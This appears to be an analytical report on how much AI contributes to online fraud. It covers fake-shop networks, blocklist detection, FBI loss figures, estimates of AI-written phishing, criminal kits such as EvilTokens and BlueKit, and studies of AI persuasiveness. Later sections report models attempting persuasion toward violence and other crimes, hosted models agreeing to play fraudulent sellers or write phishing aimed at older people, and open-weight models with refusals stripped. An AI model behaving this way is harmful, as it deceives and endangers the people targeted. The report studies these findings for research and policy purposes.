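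The largest known network of fake shops, DoppelCart, shows no sign of AI. In September 2026, the German security company Nebty described its 118,787 domains, which host shops that copy real retailers' products, pictures and branding. Malwarebytes' *More than 100,000 fake stores are out to steal your card details* (2026) reports that the shops send card details and the one-time codes that banks use to confirm payments to the criminals as customers enter them. Nebty grouped the domains by shared technical features, so the network may have more than one operator.

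BogusBazaar is a useful comparison because it was taking orders by 2021, before AI could cheaply build a website. *BogusBazaar* (Marx, 2024) describes a core team that ran the servers and software, and franchisees who managed the shops.

| | BogusBazaar | DoppelCart |
|---|---|---|
| Year described | 2024 | 2026 |
| Domains | More than 75,000 | 118,787 |
| Active when described | About 22,500 | More than 105,000 |
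| Goods | Mainly branded shoes and clothing | Copies of more than 44,000 brands' ranges |
| How the shops were made | Semi-automatically, with standard shop software | 96% of confirmed shops share identical build files |
| Evidence of AI | None | None |

(ThaiCERT's *DoppelCart Fake Online Store Network Uses More Than 119,000 Domains to Steal* (2026) gives the number of DoppelCart shops still active.)

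DoppelCart had more than four times as many live shops, but AI probably doesn't explain the difference. Its shops share files and only 27 underlying shop systems, which suggests that a single template was copied many times. If that template had cost $50,000 to develop, the cost spread over 118,787 domains would be 42 cents a shop, and AI could have saved at most that much by doing all the programming for free.

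BogusBazaar's shops sold so little on average that each new one had to cost very little, and the network achieved that without AI. It handled more than a million orders worth over $50 million in about three years, or roughly 13 orders and $670 per domain. Some of those payments failed, though the group could also profit from stolen card details.

AI might still have helped DoppelCart imitate so many companies, but the number of shops per brand gives little support for this. Zach Edwards, an analyst at Silent Push, told McCarty Carino that small brands with no experience of such attacks were suddenly facing them, and her article attributes this to AI. However, DoppelCart averages fewer than three shops per brand, whereas the 100,000 sites that Netcraft classed as AI-generated average about 500 per brand. DoppelCart, which shows no evidence of using AI, reached far more small brands than those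 sites did, apparently just by copying the brands' catalogues automatically.

### How sites are caught and how long they last

Copying makes fake shops cheap to build, but it also helps investigators find them. After recognising one DoppelCart shop, they can search for others with the same files. The 20,000 shops in the Malwarebytes investigation shared 36 internet addresses, and a typical BogusBazaar server hosted about 200 shops. Searching for matching files would work less well if AI gave every shop its own code and text, but the shops would still share servers and payment accounts.

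Most shoppers rely instead on a blocklist, a list of dangerous sites that trigger a browser warning. *ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček and colleagues, 2026) measured how many new scam sites four blocklist services catch. Its detector, also called ReDence, uses two small AI models to explore a website, fill in its forms with invented details and check its claims elsewhere. During four weeks in October 2026, the detector examined 552,809 newly certified websites and flagged 4,054. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed that 4,042 were scams.

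| Protection | Sites that steal passwords, first check | Other scam sites, first check | All, first check | All, after seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | 44.1% | 7.9% | 16.3% | 33.0% |
| Microsoft SmartScreen | 41.6% | 7.3% | 15.2% | 31.3% |
| Malwarebytes Browser Guard | 36.8% | 9.7% | 16.0% | 38.4% |
| Norton Safe Web | 49.9% | 11.2% | 20.1% | 46.1% |
| At least one of the four | 61.2% | 17.4% | 27.5% | not given |
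| Site already offline | 34.8% | 12.6% | 17.7% | 41.3% |

The first check came when the sites were very new, so it shows how well people are protected at the start, when a scammer may be buying ads. The seven-day figures are probably too favourable, because Kaur and colleagues had reported every site to the blocklists and hosting companies. Hosting companies confirmed that these reports helped them remove 583 sites. If all of those would otherwise have stayed up, about 27% of the sites would have been offline after a week instead of 41%.

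Fake shops stay online much longer than fake bank sites. After seven days, 80.5% of the sites impersonating banks and card companies were offline, compared with only 30.9% of the online shopping scams. The shops that did go offline took a median of 138 hours, compared with 40 hours for the bank sites. Most of the shops were still online when the study's seven days of monitoring ended, so their typical lifespan is unknown.

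Netcraft, by contrast, reports a median time of 33 minutes to remove a site, which it presents as a match for the speed of AI site builders. But the median covers only sites that Netcraft knows about and succeeds in removing. A fake shop that nobody reports for a month is missing from the median during that time, and if Netcraft starts timing at the report, that month is never counted.

Kaur and colleagues compared sites by type of scam, not by how they were built, so their results can't show whether AI-built sites last longer. Their sample may also contain few sites hosted on an AI builder's own domain, which are the easiest to identify as AI-built. They found new sites through public records of security certificates, and sites on a builder's domain usually share the builder's certificate instead of getting a new one.

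### Why shops that steal no password are missed

A phishing page that steals passwords usually has to imitate a particular company. Software can compare its logo and layout with the real ones, check its address and detect the request for a password. A fake shop with made-up family owners has no original to compare it with, and its request for payment doesn't distinguish it from a real shop.

The evidence may also be several pages into a site. One site that ReDence caught offered a free backpack in the name of the retailer Dick's Sporting Goods. The first page had a countdown and comments from happy winners. ReDence let the countdown run out and found that it started again. It then completed a survey, a prize game and a delivery form before the site asked for card details to claim the backpack. A scanner that looked only at the first page would have missed most of this evidence.

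Other fake shops can't be proved fraudulent until customers complain. Recorded Future points out that these reports come late because customers authorise the payment themselves. They complain only when the goods fail to arrive or turn out to be worthless, and by then the shop may have closed or moved on to another product. Passwords stolen through phishing tend to cause trouble sooner, and the bank or company being imitated has its own reasons to get the page removed. Nobody has the same interest in pursuing a shop that doesn't impersonate a real business.

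Honest new businesses look suspicious in the same ways as fake storefronts. A larger model that Kaur and colleagues used to train ReDence wrongly flagged 34 of 1,200 legitimate sites because it gave too much weight to features such as a recently registered domain, a short product list and a lack of reviews. People also find it hard to tell the two apart. Two experienced investigators, given two minutes per site, both recognised only 37 of 60 scam sites.

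More time and better tools help detect fake shops, including those that steal no passwords. An older detector designed for shopping scams caught 81.9% of them in the researchers' tests, and ReDence caught 98% of all the scam sites, taking a median of 44 seconds on each. The blocklists may miss these shops because they mainly target password theft, or because blocklist operators are reluctant to block a real business by mistake.

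Two results that are hard to reconcile make it unclear how serious that second problem is. In testing, ReDence wrongly flagged 47 of 1,500 legitimate sites, or 3.1%. At that rate, it would have raised about 17,000 false alarms among the sites it examined in October, but the researchers counted only 12. They had chosen legitimate test sites that resembled the scams, which explains some of the difference, but probably not all of a more than thousandfold gap. If they accepted ReDence's conclusions too readily when checking by hand, some of the scams that the blocklists "missed" were honest businesses. The hosting companies' 583 confirmed removals suggest that many were real scams.

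Only about 0.7% of the sites ReDence examined were confirmed scams. At the false-alarm rate from the test, fewer than one in five of its warnings would have been correct, and a browser relying on those warnings would have turned customers away from thousands of real shops. At the October rate, 99.7% of its warnings would have been correct. Only at the October rate could browsers use the detector to protect shoppers, and perhaps the AI agents that Wu and colleagues found paying on scam sites.

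## How much AI shows up in actual fraud

Experiments show what AI can do for a fraudster, but not how many fraudsters use it. The best-known official figure is the FBI's $893 million, the amount Americans reported losing in 2025 to crimes involving AI. That total depends on what victims happened to mention, so it doesn't directly measure AI fraud.

### How the FBI arrived at $893 million

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). It labels 22,364 complaints as AI-related, or 2.2% of the roughly one million received. These AI-related complaints account for 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

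The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Its analysts review complaints and may correct the type of crime or the amount lost, but the definition doesn't require evidence that the criminal used AI. The count therefore probably misses some fraud that used AI and includes some that didn't. Someone who fell for a well-written email has no particular reason to mention AI, but someone who invested in a fake company that claimed to trade with AI probably would, even if the fraudsters wrote every word themselves. The overcount could be large, because investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses.

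| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Share of complaints of this type | AI-related losses | Share of losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Non-payment or non-delivery | 609 | 1.1% | $3.7 million | 0.7% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
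| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million | 4.8% |

(In business email compromise, criminals hijack or imitate a work email account to redirect a payment. The FBI's full breakdown by crime covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints, so some of these shares may be too low.)

The FBI says AI-related investment losses are a small part of the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud, and takes this as a sign that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That may be true, but the share would also be small if most investment fraud used no AI.

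### Losses were rising before ChatGPT

Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, almost two and a half times as much, and then doubled to $20.9 billion by 2025. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so losses were growing faster before its release than after it.

The FBI's data can't show that AI increased losses, because the bureau did not track AI-related complaints before 2025. Fortra's *AI and Cryptocurrency Scams Are Costing Americans Billions, FBI Reports* nonetheless refers to the role of AI in "increasing those losses". Even if AI caused all $893 million of the losses in AI-related complaints in 2025, and had cost victims nothing the year before, it would explain only about a fifth of the $4.3 billion increase in total losses. People aged 60 and over account for about two thirds of that increase. Their losses rose by 59% in a year, and AI-related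 complaints made up 4.5% of their 2025 losses, about the same share as for everyone.

Reported losses can also rise because more victims come forward. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, the FTC has estimated that fraud may have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times what they reported. If that estimate is right, a small rise in the share of victims who report could look like a large rise in fraud.

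There is little sign of an AI-driven surge in the number of phishing attacks. Phishing complaints to the FBI fell from nearly 300,000 in 2023 to 193,000 in 2024 and then barely changed (Strozniak, 2026, *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025*). The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body that counts phishing websites, reported totals of 3.76 million for 2024 and 3.8 million for 2025 (*Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025*). In June 2026 APWG recorded its highest monthly number since April 2023, but the total for that quarter was still 5% below the same quarter of 2025.

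### How much phishing and spam AI writes

Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda have made the most careful estimate. They studied hundreds of thousands of spam and fraudulent emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. Nobody can say for certain whether a model wrote a particular email, but hardly any criminals had a suitable model before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so a detector that flagged an email from that period as AI-written was almost certainly wrong. The researchers used these older emails to measure three detectors' false alarms, and tested how well the detectors recognised emails they had generated with models.

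Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that by April 2025 AI had generated 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise. These figures come from the most precise of three detectors, and the researchers consider them conservative. All three detectors showed a steady rise in AI use after ChatGPT's release.

These estimates could be too high, mainly if people's own writing has changed since 2022, perhaps because they have picked up phrases from AI. Suppose the detector now wrongly flags 5% of human-written emails and catches every AI-written one. The true AI-written share would then be about 48% for spam, close to the original estimate, and 9% for business email compromise, a third lower than estimated. Both shares would be higher if the detector missed some AI-written emails.

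Neither figure measures the share of phishing written by AI, because much spam is unwanted advertising and business email compromise is a specialised fraud aimed at people who can authorise payments. The estimates also don't separate emails a model wrote from those a person drafted and a model tidied up.

The estimates of how much phishing involves AI range from less than 5% to 86%, and they come from companies that sell protection against phishing. Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report* gives some of the lowest estimates, and KnowBe4, which also trains employees to recognise phishing, gives the highest.

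| Estimate | Which emails or attacks | Sign of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barracuda and universities, April 2025 | Spam detected by Barracuda | Wording | 51% |
| Barracuda and universities, April 2025 | Business email compromise detected by Barracuda | Wording | 14% |
| Hoxhunt, January to November 2025 | Phishing that passed filters and that users reported | Traces such as comments in the email's code | Under 5% |
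| Hoxhunt, December 2025 | Same | Same | 56% |
| Hoxhunt, January 2026 | Same | Same | 40% |
| KnowBe4, six months to early 2026 | Phishing attacks | AI used "in some capacity" | 86% |

In April 2025, one method found AI in half of spam, while another found it in less than 5% of phishing. Criminals may use AI less for phishing than for bulk advertising, but the two methods also look for different things. SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays* explains that Hoxhunt's signs of AI include descriptive comments in an email's code. These comments won't appear if a fraudster pastes a chatbot's text into an ordinary email.

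This also makes it hard to interpret the jump in Hoxhunt's figure from 4% to 56% in one month around Christmas. Most of the increase could have come from a few large campaigns, or from one popular kit that leaves comments in its code, much as a single group produced the sharpest rise in Netcraft's count of AI-written scam sites. It is unlikely that half the world's phishers started using AI in that month. Hoxhunt also sees only emails that get past filters, so the share would jump if AI-written emails became better at evading filters, even if criminals sent no more of them.

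KnowBe4's estimate is high partly because its definition is broad. According to Enterprise Security Tech, it covers any attack that used AI in some capacity, and the uses it describes include researching the target. An email that a person wrote could therefore count if AI helped research the target. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* reports that Kaseya, another security company, took its figure of 83% from other industry research.

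Personalisation is probably rarer than AI writing in general. The evidence is indirect. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* used models to rate 6,000 real phishing emails from APWG's database. It classified about two thirds as spear phishing but found personalisation in only 8.6% of these, compared with 75% to 92% of the emails that models wrote for the study. Some of the real emails may predate capable models, and people are less likely to recognise and report well-personalised ones. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that most criminals were not yet using AI to personalise emails as the study did.

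### Two criminal services that use AI

EvilTokens, a criminal service that launched on Telegram in mid-February 2026, appears to personalise its messages. Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* reports 344 victim organisations in a single wave of attacks, with no two messages alike. The service helps its customers break into Microsoft 365 accounts by exploiting a genuine Microsoft login process for devices on which typing is awkward, such as televisions. The victim approves a login on Microsoft's own site without realising that the device belongs to a criminal, so there is no fake page to spot and an extra login code offers no protection.

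Huntress, a security company, also published the widely repeated figure of a 1,380% rise in attacks between the last six months of 2025 and the first four months of 2026. The figure covers all the device code phishing that Huntress observed, whether or not the criminals used EvilTokens or AI. That is almost 15 times as many attacks, and if the figure compares raw totals, the monthly rate rose about 22-fold because the second period is shorter. The percentage doesn't show how common these attacks are, since a rise from 10 to 148 would give the same result as one from 1,000 to 14,800. Paubox's *EvilTokens device code phishing attacks surge 1380%* adds that more than half of the incidents belonged to two large waves.

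AI was probably not the main cause of the rise. Czybik and colleagues estimated that personalisation almost triples the click rate. That estimate is probably too high, for the reasons given earlier, and still falls far short of explaining a 15-fold rise. More likely, criminals adopted device code phishing because it gets around extra login checks and because kits made it easy to use. EvilTokens was not the only such kit. ThaiCERT's *Surge in Device Code Phishing Attacks* (2026), which separately estimates a 37-fold increase, counts at least 11 that offer the technique.

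AI may still have made each attack more effective. According to Cisco Talos' *ARToken inside an EvilTokens affiliate panel targeting Microsoft 365*, Microsoft reported in April 2026 that the campaign used AI to personalise messages and succeeded much more often than earlier attacks of this kind. But the criminals had also automated the steps after a successful login, so we can't credit the higher success rate to AI writing alone.

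BlueKit is weaker evidence of AI use. Varonis' *Meet Bluekit* (2026) describes a kit that combines services criminals used to buy from separate sellers, including more than 40 website templates and automatic domain registration. It also has an AI assistant, whose default model was an open-weight one with its refusals removed, according to VPNCentral's *Bluekit phishing kit turns domain setup, 2FA lures, and session hijacking*. When Varonis tried the assistant, it produced a draft with gaps that a person would have had to fill in. BlueKit was still under development, according to SecurityWeek, and Varonis had not linked it to any real attack. For now, its templates and automatic registration would probably save a criminal more work than its AI.

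### What AI companies can see

AI companies can directly observe how criminals use their models. OpenAI's reports from 2026, cited earlier, describe investment scammers who targeted golf-playing doctors and a Cambodian network that demanded made-up fees. These cases are stronger evidence than a detector's estimate, because OpenAI could see what the scammers had asked its models to do. Google has also reported that hackers are trying to use Gemini to improve their attacks, according to ITPro.

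Such reports show that criminals use the models, but can't show how common this is. A company finds only some of the abuse on its own service, and none of what happens on an open-weight model that a criminal runs privately. If companies block more scammers, their reports may describe less fraud only because the scammers have moved to models like BlueKit's. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) notes that cybercriminals are making gains even though most lack the money and computing power to use the most advanced AI.

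### The case that AI only makes old scams cheaper

Wei Hao, lead author of a study that measured AI-written spam, says in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) that attackers mainly use AI to correct typos and grammar and have not changed their strategies. AI-written emails expressed about as much urgency as human-written ones. The main novelty was that attackers seemed to be testing different wordings of the same email to see which worked best, as advertisers have long done.

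Writing may also be a small part of what limits fraud. In courier scams, a model can help persuade a victim to hand over gold or cash, but the criminals still need a person to collect it. The FBI received about 725 complaints about these scams in 2025, with losses of $311.8 million, or about $430,000 per complaint. That is more than the $215.8 million lost in all 191,561 phishing complaints. The comparison understates the harm from phishing, because the FBI gives each complaint only one type, and a stolen password can lead to a loss that it records as another crime.

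Cryptocurrency makes it easier to collect money from victims, and 54% of the losses reported to the FBI involved it, compared with 4% for AI. Cryptocurrency investment fraud alone cost victims $7.2 billion, and the FBI says it depends largely on criminal groups that force trafficked people to run the scams. Tom's Hardware's *$21 billion stolen from more than 1 million Americans due to cybercrime* reports that an FBI team has frozen more than $678 million in stolen funds across 3,900 incidents. Freezing funds works equally well whether a person or a model deceived the victim.

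Reaching victims can matter as much as collecting their money. Quartz (2026) reports that losses from scams that began on social media grew eightfold from 2020 to 2025, to more than $2.1 billion. Scams that began on Facebook alone caused greater losses than text message and email scams combined. Consumer Federation of America (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta, Facebook's owner, allows suspicious advertisers up to 32 automated strikes for financial fraud before it bans them. A stricter limit could prevent many scams, whether people or AI wrote the ads. Criminals can also expand without AI, as the largest known network of fake shops apparently did.

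### The case that cheaper scams are a serious change

Making an old scam cheaper can still create new victims, because it becomes profitable to target people who were once not worth the cost. Anyone who receives a greater number of personalised scam emails as a result has to spot a larger share of them to stay as safe as before.

The flat number of phishing sites and complaints is evidence against a large increase in volume up to 2025, but weaker evidence about personalisation. If criminals sent the same number of emails but fooled twice as many people, APWG's count of websites would not change. The FBI's count of complaints might not change much either, since many victims never report. Phishing losses among people aged 60 and over rose from $20.2 million in 2024 to $77.0 million in 2025, which is consistent with more convincing emails. But their phishing complaints also doubled, so part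 of the rise may come from more attacks or more reporting in this age group.

The reply's strongest point is that victims notice little. The Columbia team found AI writing in 14% of business email compromise emails by April 2025, but only 0.5% of complaints to the FBI about that crime in 2025 mentioned AI. The samples differ, because Barracuda had caught the emails, while most of the complaints presumably involve attacks that succeeded. Even so, the gap is about 25-fold, and the most obvious explanation is that victims failed to recognise AI. The $893 million figure could therefore be far too low for frauds in which AI wrote the messages, even if it is too high for investment schemes that merely advertised AI.

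Knowing that AI use is undercounted doesn't tell us how much harm AI causes, since many frauds that used AI would have succeeded with a human-written message. To help narrow the uncertainty, the FBI could run a calibrated detector on messages that victims submit with their complaints, starting with those from before ChatGPT. It could then compare losses from AI-written and human-written frauds of the same type and year, and check whether AI-written messages reach people whom criminals previously ignored.

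## Whether stronger models deceive people better

The harm from AI-assisted fraud depends partly on whether each new generation of models deceives people better than the last. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on changing political opinions, which researchers can run without defrauding anyone. Larger models are only slightly more persuasive. Training or instructing a model to persuade often improves its persuasiveness more than making it larger does, and this works on small models too.

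### Why it is hard to measure

A new model usually differs from an older one in several ways, which may include its size, its training, new tools such as web search, and its willingness to follow dubious instructions. Studies from different years also test different people. In Hoxhunt's series, AI-written emails got slightly fewer clicks in 2025 than in 2023, even though by then they had overtaken those of human specialists.

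Comparing even two experiments by the same team, three months apart, can be misleading. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), chatbots argued with Americans about the minimum wage or about cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. The researchers measured how much a conversation increased the share of people who agreed with the chatbot's position, compared with a control group. The table shows their results averaged across the two issues.

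| Company | Model in August 2025 | Effect | Model in November 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 pp | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0 pp |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.5 pp | Gemini 3 | 14.4 pp |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 15.4 pp | GPT-5 | 15.2 pp |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 15.8 pp | Grok 4 | 11.4 pp |

The newer models appear slightly less persuasive, probably because the experiment's design changed. In August the chatbots argued the same side of each issue with everyone, and in November they argued against whatever the participant already believed. Grok 4 was tested both times, and its effect fell by more than four points. Relative to Grok, Claude's lead grew from about 3 points to about 7, and GPT went from level to about 4 points ahead. That suggests some improvement, but these leads have margins of error of several points, and the new design may have reduced Grok's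 effect more than the others'.

The instructions mattered as much as the model. In November, when the researchers simply asked the models to persuade, GPT-5 had an effect of 20.4 pp and Claude 17.4 pp. When they told the models to rely on information, GPT-5's effect fell to 11.0 pp and Claude's rose to 20.3 pp.

Automated tests, in which another model usually plays the person to be persuaded, avoid the problem of changing audiences, but different tests often rank the same models differently. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares nine published tests on the same 15 models, from small ones released in 2023 to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Seven models came first on at least one test. Among the eight tests that gave stable results, the average correlation between two rankings was 0.25, and for the five most advanced models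 it was zero. A claim that one leading model is more persuasive than another may therefore hold only for the test behind it, and none of these tests measures how people would respond.

### What larger models add

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement of how model size affects persuasion. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers measured changes in opinion on the same 0-to-100 scale as the later experiments with debaters and canvassers.

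The researchers measured a model's scale by the computation used to train it. They gave a set of open-weight models identical further training to separate the effect of scale from other differences. They also tested commercial models, whose developers use their own, mostly secret training methods. The last column of the table multiplies the gain by three to show what a thousandfold increase in computation would add if the trend held.

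| Models | Gain per tenfold increase (95% interval) | Gain from three tenfold increases |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.59 pp (1.07 to 2.13) | 4.8 pp (3.2 to 6.4) |
| Identical further training | 1.83 pp (1.42 to 2.25) | 5.5 pp (4.3 to 6.8) |
| Developers' own training | 0.32 pp (−1.18 to 1.85) | 1.0 pp (−3.5 to 5.6) |

GPT-4.5, one of the largest models in the study, moved opinions by 10.5 points. On the main estimate, a model trained with a thousand times as much computation would move them by about 15.3 points, or 45% more. Nobody has tested a model trained with anywhere near that much computation in this way, so the trend could flatten or steepen before that point.

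The last row, which covers the kind of model most people use, is the least certain. Differences in training can easily hide the effect of size in these models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points, although both were thought to be the same size. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computation, a gain that large from scale alone would take about 160 times as much computation. The newer GPT-4o also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both thought to be considerably larger. A fraudster who switches to the latest model may therefore gain a lot or nothing, and the model's size is a poor predictor of the gain.

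### Single messages and conversations

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), tested single messages. The researchers recruited 25,982 American adults and showed most of them a short text written by one of 24 models or by a human researcher. Each tenfold increase in a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, added about 2.9 percentage points to its persuasive effect. On that trend, going from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion would add 2.9 points, but adding another 2.9 would take 700 billion parameters. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, then among the best models available, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

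The conversation study found the same kind of curve, in which each further point requires a larger increase in scale than the last. The two slopes are not directly comparable, because one study counted parameters and the other computation. The studies differ more in what they imply about future models. In the single-message study, larger models apparently did better because they more reliably wrote coherent text, stayed on topic and argued for the side they were given. After the researchers adjusted for this, size no longer had a significant effect. The leading models already had perfect scores for coherence and staying on topic, so larger models could not become more persuasive by improving on these measures.

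Phishing emails are single messages, like the political messages, but they may still have room to improve. At Braunschweig, a human specialist's emails got more than twice as many clicks as emails that small models wrote from the same information. A stronger model might close some of that gap by choosing better facts and making fewer mistakes with them. This is an inference, because the political messages required no research on the reader.

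A strong model has more to do in a conversation, where it has to work out what the other person doubts, address those doubts, and keep finding new claims, which the experiments with debaters and canvassers linked to persuasion. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found GPT-4o 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 52% more. The larger model gained more from conversation, but two models are not enough to establish a trend.

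Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, found a much wider gap, with a small model playing the target. On a seven-point scale, DeepSeek-R1 moved this target by 0.23 points with one message and by 1.27 over three rounds. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters moved it by 0.04 and 0.42, so DeepSeek's lead grew from 0.19 points to 0.85. The result depended heavily on the target, though. When either of two other small models took that role, the extra rounds added only about a third of a point to DeepSeek's effect, instead of a full point.

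*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also describes an experiment by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI in which more capable models changed opinions more often in conversation. Models trained to reason at length did especially well. Like the other results, this is consistent with the idea that capability helps models persuade people in conversation, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of capability from that of differences in training.

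### Training a small model to persuade

The 2025 conversation study also tested training models specifically to persuade. The most successful method used a second model to predict which of several possible replies would change the listener's mind most. This raised the persuasive effect of open-weight models by an average of 2.3 points, the same gain the main trend predicts from a roughly 30-fold increase in computation. The effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, small enough for an individual to run, rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies varied less and left the second model little to choose from.

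But a version of GPT-4o chose the small model's replies, and the researchers had trained it on 56,283 conversations with paid participants. The obstacle for a lone fraudster would be collecting so many conversations with known outcomes, rather than computing power.

Telling models to argue with facts and evidence is free, and it raised their average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Chen and colleagues, however, found no such average benefit with newer models. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would reach 15.9 points, slightly more than GPT-4.5 would reach with the thousandfold increase in scale.

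The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, but the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use invented information, it made more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive. A fraudster has to lie about some things, such as who is writing, but additional lies may not make the message more persuasive.

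*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that a small model can also become more persuasive without a larger one choosing its replies. In the study, 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. Some texts came from an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters that the researchers had trained to stop refusing requests. Others came from the same model after further training on persuasive arguments. The further training increased the average change in opinion from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's scale, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Another stage, which trained the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, had no detectable benefit.

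The trained model also did much better than GPT-4, but in this study GPT-4 was no more persuasive than a neutral text. That is odd because other experiments have found GPT-4 models persuasive, and in a supplementary analysis in the same paper, GPT-4 did better than the neutral text among people with low, medium and high initial agreement. The comparison between the two versions of the small model is more useful than the one with GPT-4, though Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister their analysis.

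Hackenburg and colleagues gained almost nothing by training models on successful conversations, whereas Dalmiere and colleagues got their whole improvement from training on persuasive arguments. Both results may be right, since the studies used different methods and formats. Together they show that training can make a small model more persuasive, but not that any one training method does so reliably.

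Such training also doesn't always close the gap with the best models. Cheng and You trained a model with only 3 billion parameters by rewarding it for changing a simulated target's stance. Over three rounds, its effect rose from 0.21 points to 0.38, still far below DeepSeek-R1's 1.27. Small trained models may therefore come close to larger ones in short exchanges but fall behind when a conversation requires planning.

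### Ability and willingness

A model can score low on a deception test because it deceives poorly or because it refuses to try. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, as if the model had tried and failed. When they left out refusals and empty replies, the average correlation between the tests' rankings rose from 0.25 to 0.34.

That adjustment did not account for models that declined less openly. One test asked for paragraphs supporting false answers to factual questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the falsehood in 64% of its paragraphs. When it argued as asked, it convinced the target 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. It may have agreed mainly to defend the more believable falsehoods, in which case the 91% overstates how persuasive it is. Across all 15 models, the more capable ones scored lower on this test because they declined more often.

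Claude Fable 5.1 shows the same split. It ranked among the top two models on four of the five tests of honest persuasion, and among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. The manipulation tests include MakeMePay, a game in which the model plays a con artist. Its scores on them are weak evidence of how well it could deceive someone if it tried.

The Attempt to Persuade Eval measures only whether models are willing to persuade. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) asked models to persuade a simulated user of 600 statements, ranging from harmless opinions to incitement to serious crimes. Another model judged whether they had tried, and agreed with human judges 84% of the time. GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 59 of the 100 most harmful statements. It refused every request for direct help with the same acts, so its safety training had covered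 helping with crimes better than persuading others to commit them.

The research organisation FAR.AI, which led the work, told the developers about the results. According to its *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, persuasion attempts then fell sharply in OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and a revised version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In February 2026, Kowal, Timm and colleagues reported tests of the next models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* and found that the improvement had not lasted at every company.

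| Company | Earlier model | Harmful attempts | Later model | Harmful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 59% | GPT-5.1 | Near zero |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 Opus | About 30% | Claude Opus 4.5 | Near zero |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | Gemini 3 Pro | Almost all |

All three later models were more capable than their predecessors, so capability can't explain why two became stricter and one more compliant. Across successive versions of Gemini Pro, the rate of attempts rose and fell with no clear trend. Gemini 3 Pro made attempts in about 90% of cases when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length.

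Gemini 3 Pro may also be better at persuading people than Gemini 2.5. In Google's own tests, its odds of changing someone's belief were on average about twice as high. Google reported no evidence that it was more effective, but the tests were too small to rule that out.

The harmful statements concerned violence, trafficking, sexual abuse and torture, not fraud, so a model that refuses all of them may still help with a scam. Most of the commercially hosted models in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, described earlier, agreed to play a fraudulent seller.

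### Whom refusals stop

A developer can restrict people who use a model on its servers by training the model to refuse requests, watching for abuse, closing accounts, and replacing the model with a stricter version. These measures don't restrict someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, because that person can retrain it to stop refusing or find a copy that someone else has already changed, and the developer can't recall it.

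The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compared how much help models gave with fraud and cybercrime. Open-weight models with their safeguards removed gave substantially more help than hosted models, which consistently refused harmful requests. Help did not increase similarly with larger models, newer versions or added abilities such as web search.

Other tests have found hosted models less strict. Reuters tested whether six major chatbots would write phishing emails aimed at older people, and concluded that anyone could use such chatbots to plan and carry out a persuasive scam (republished by Carrier Management, 2025). One likely reason for the difference is that a phishing email can look much like an ordinary message from a bank or charity, so a model may not detect its purpose.

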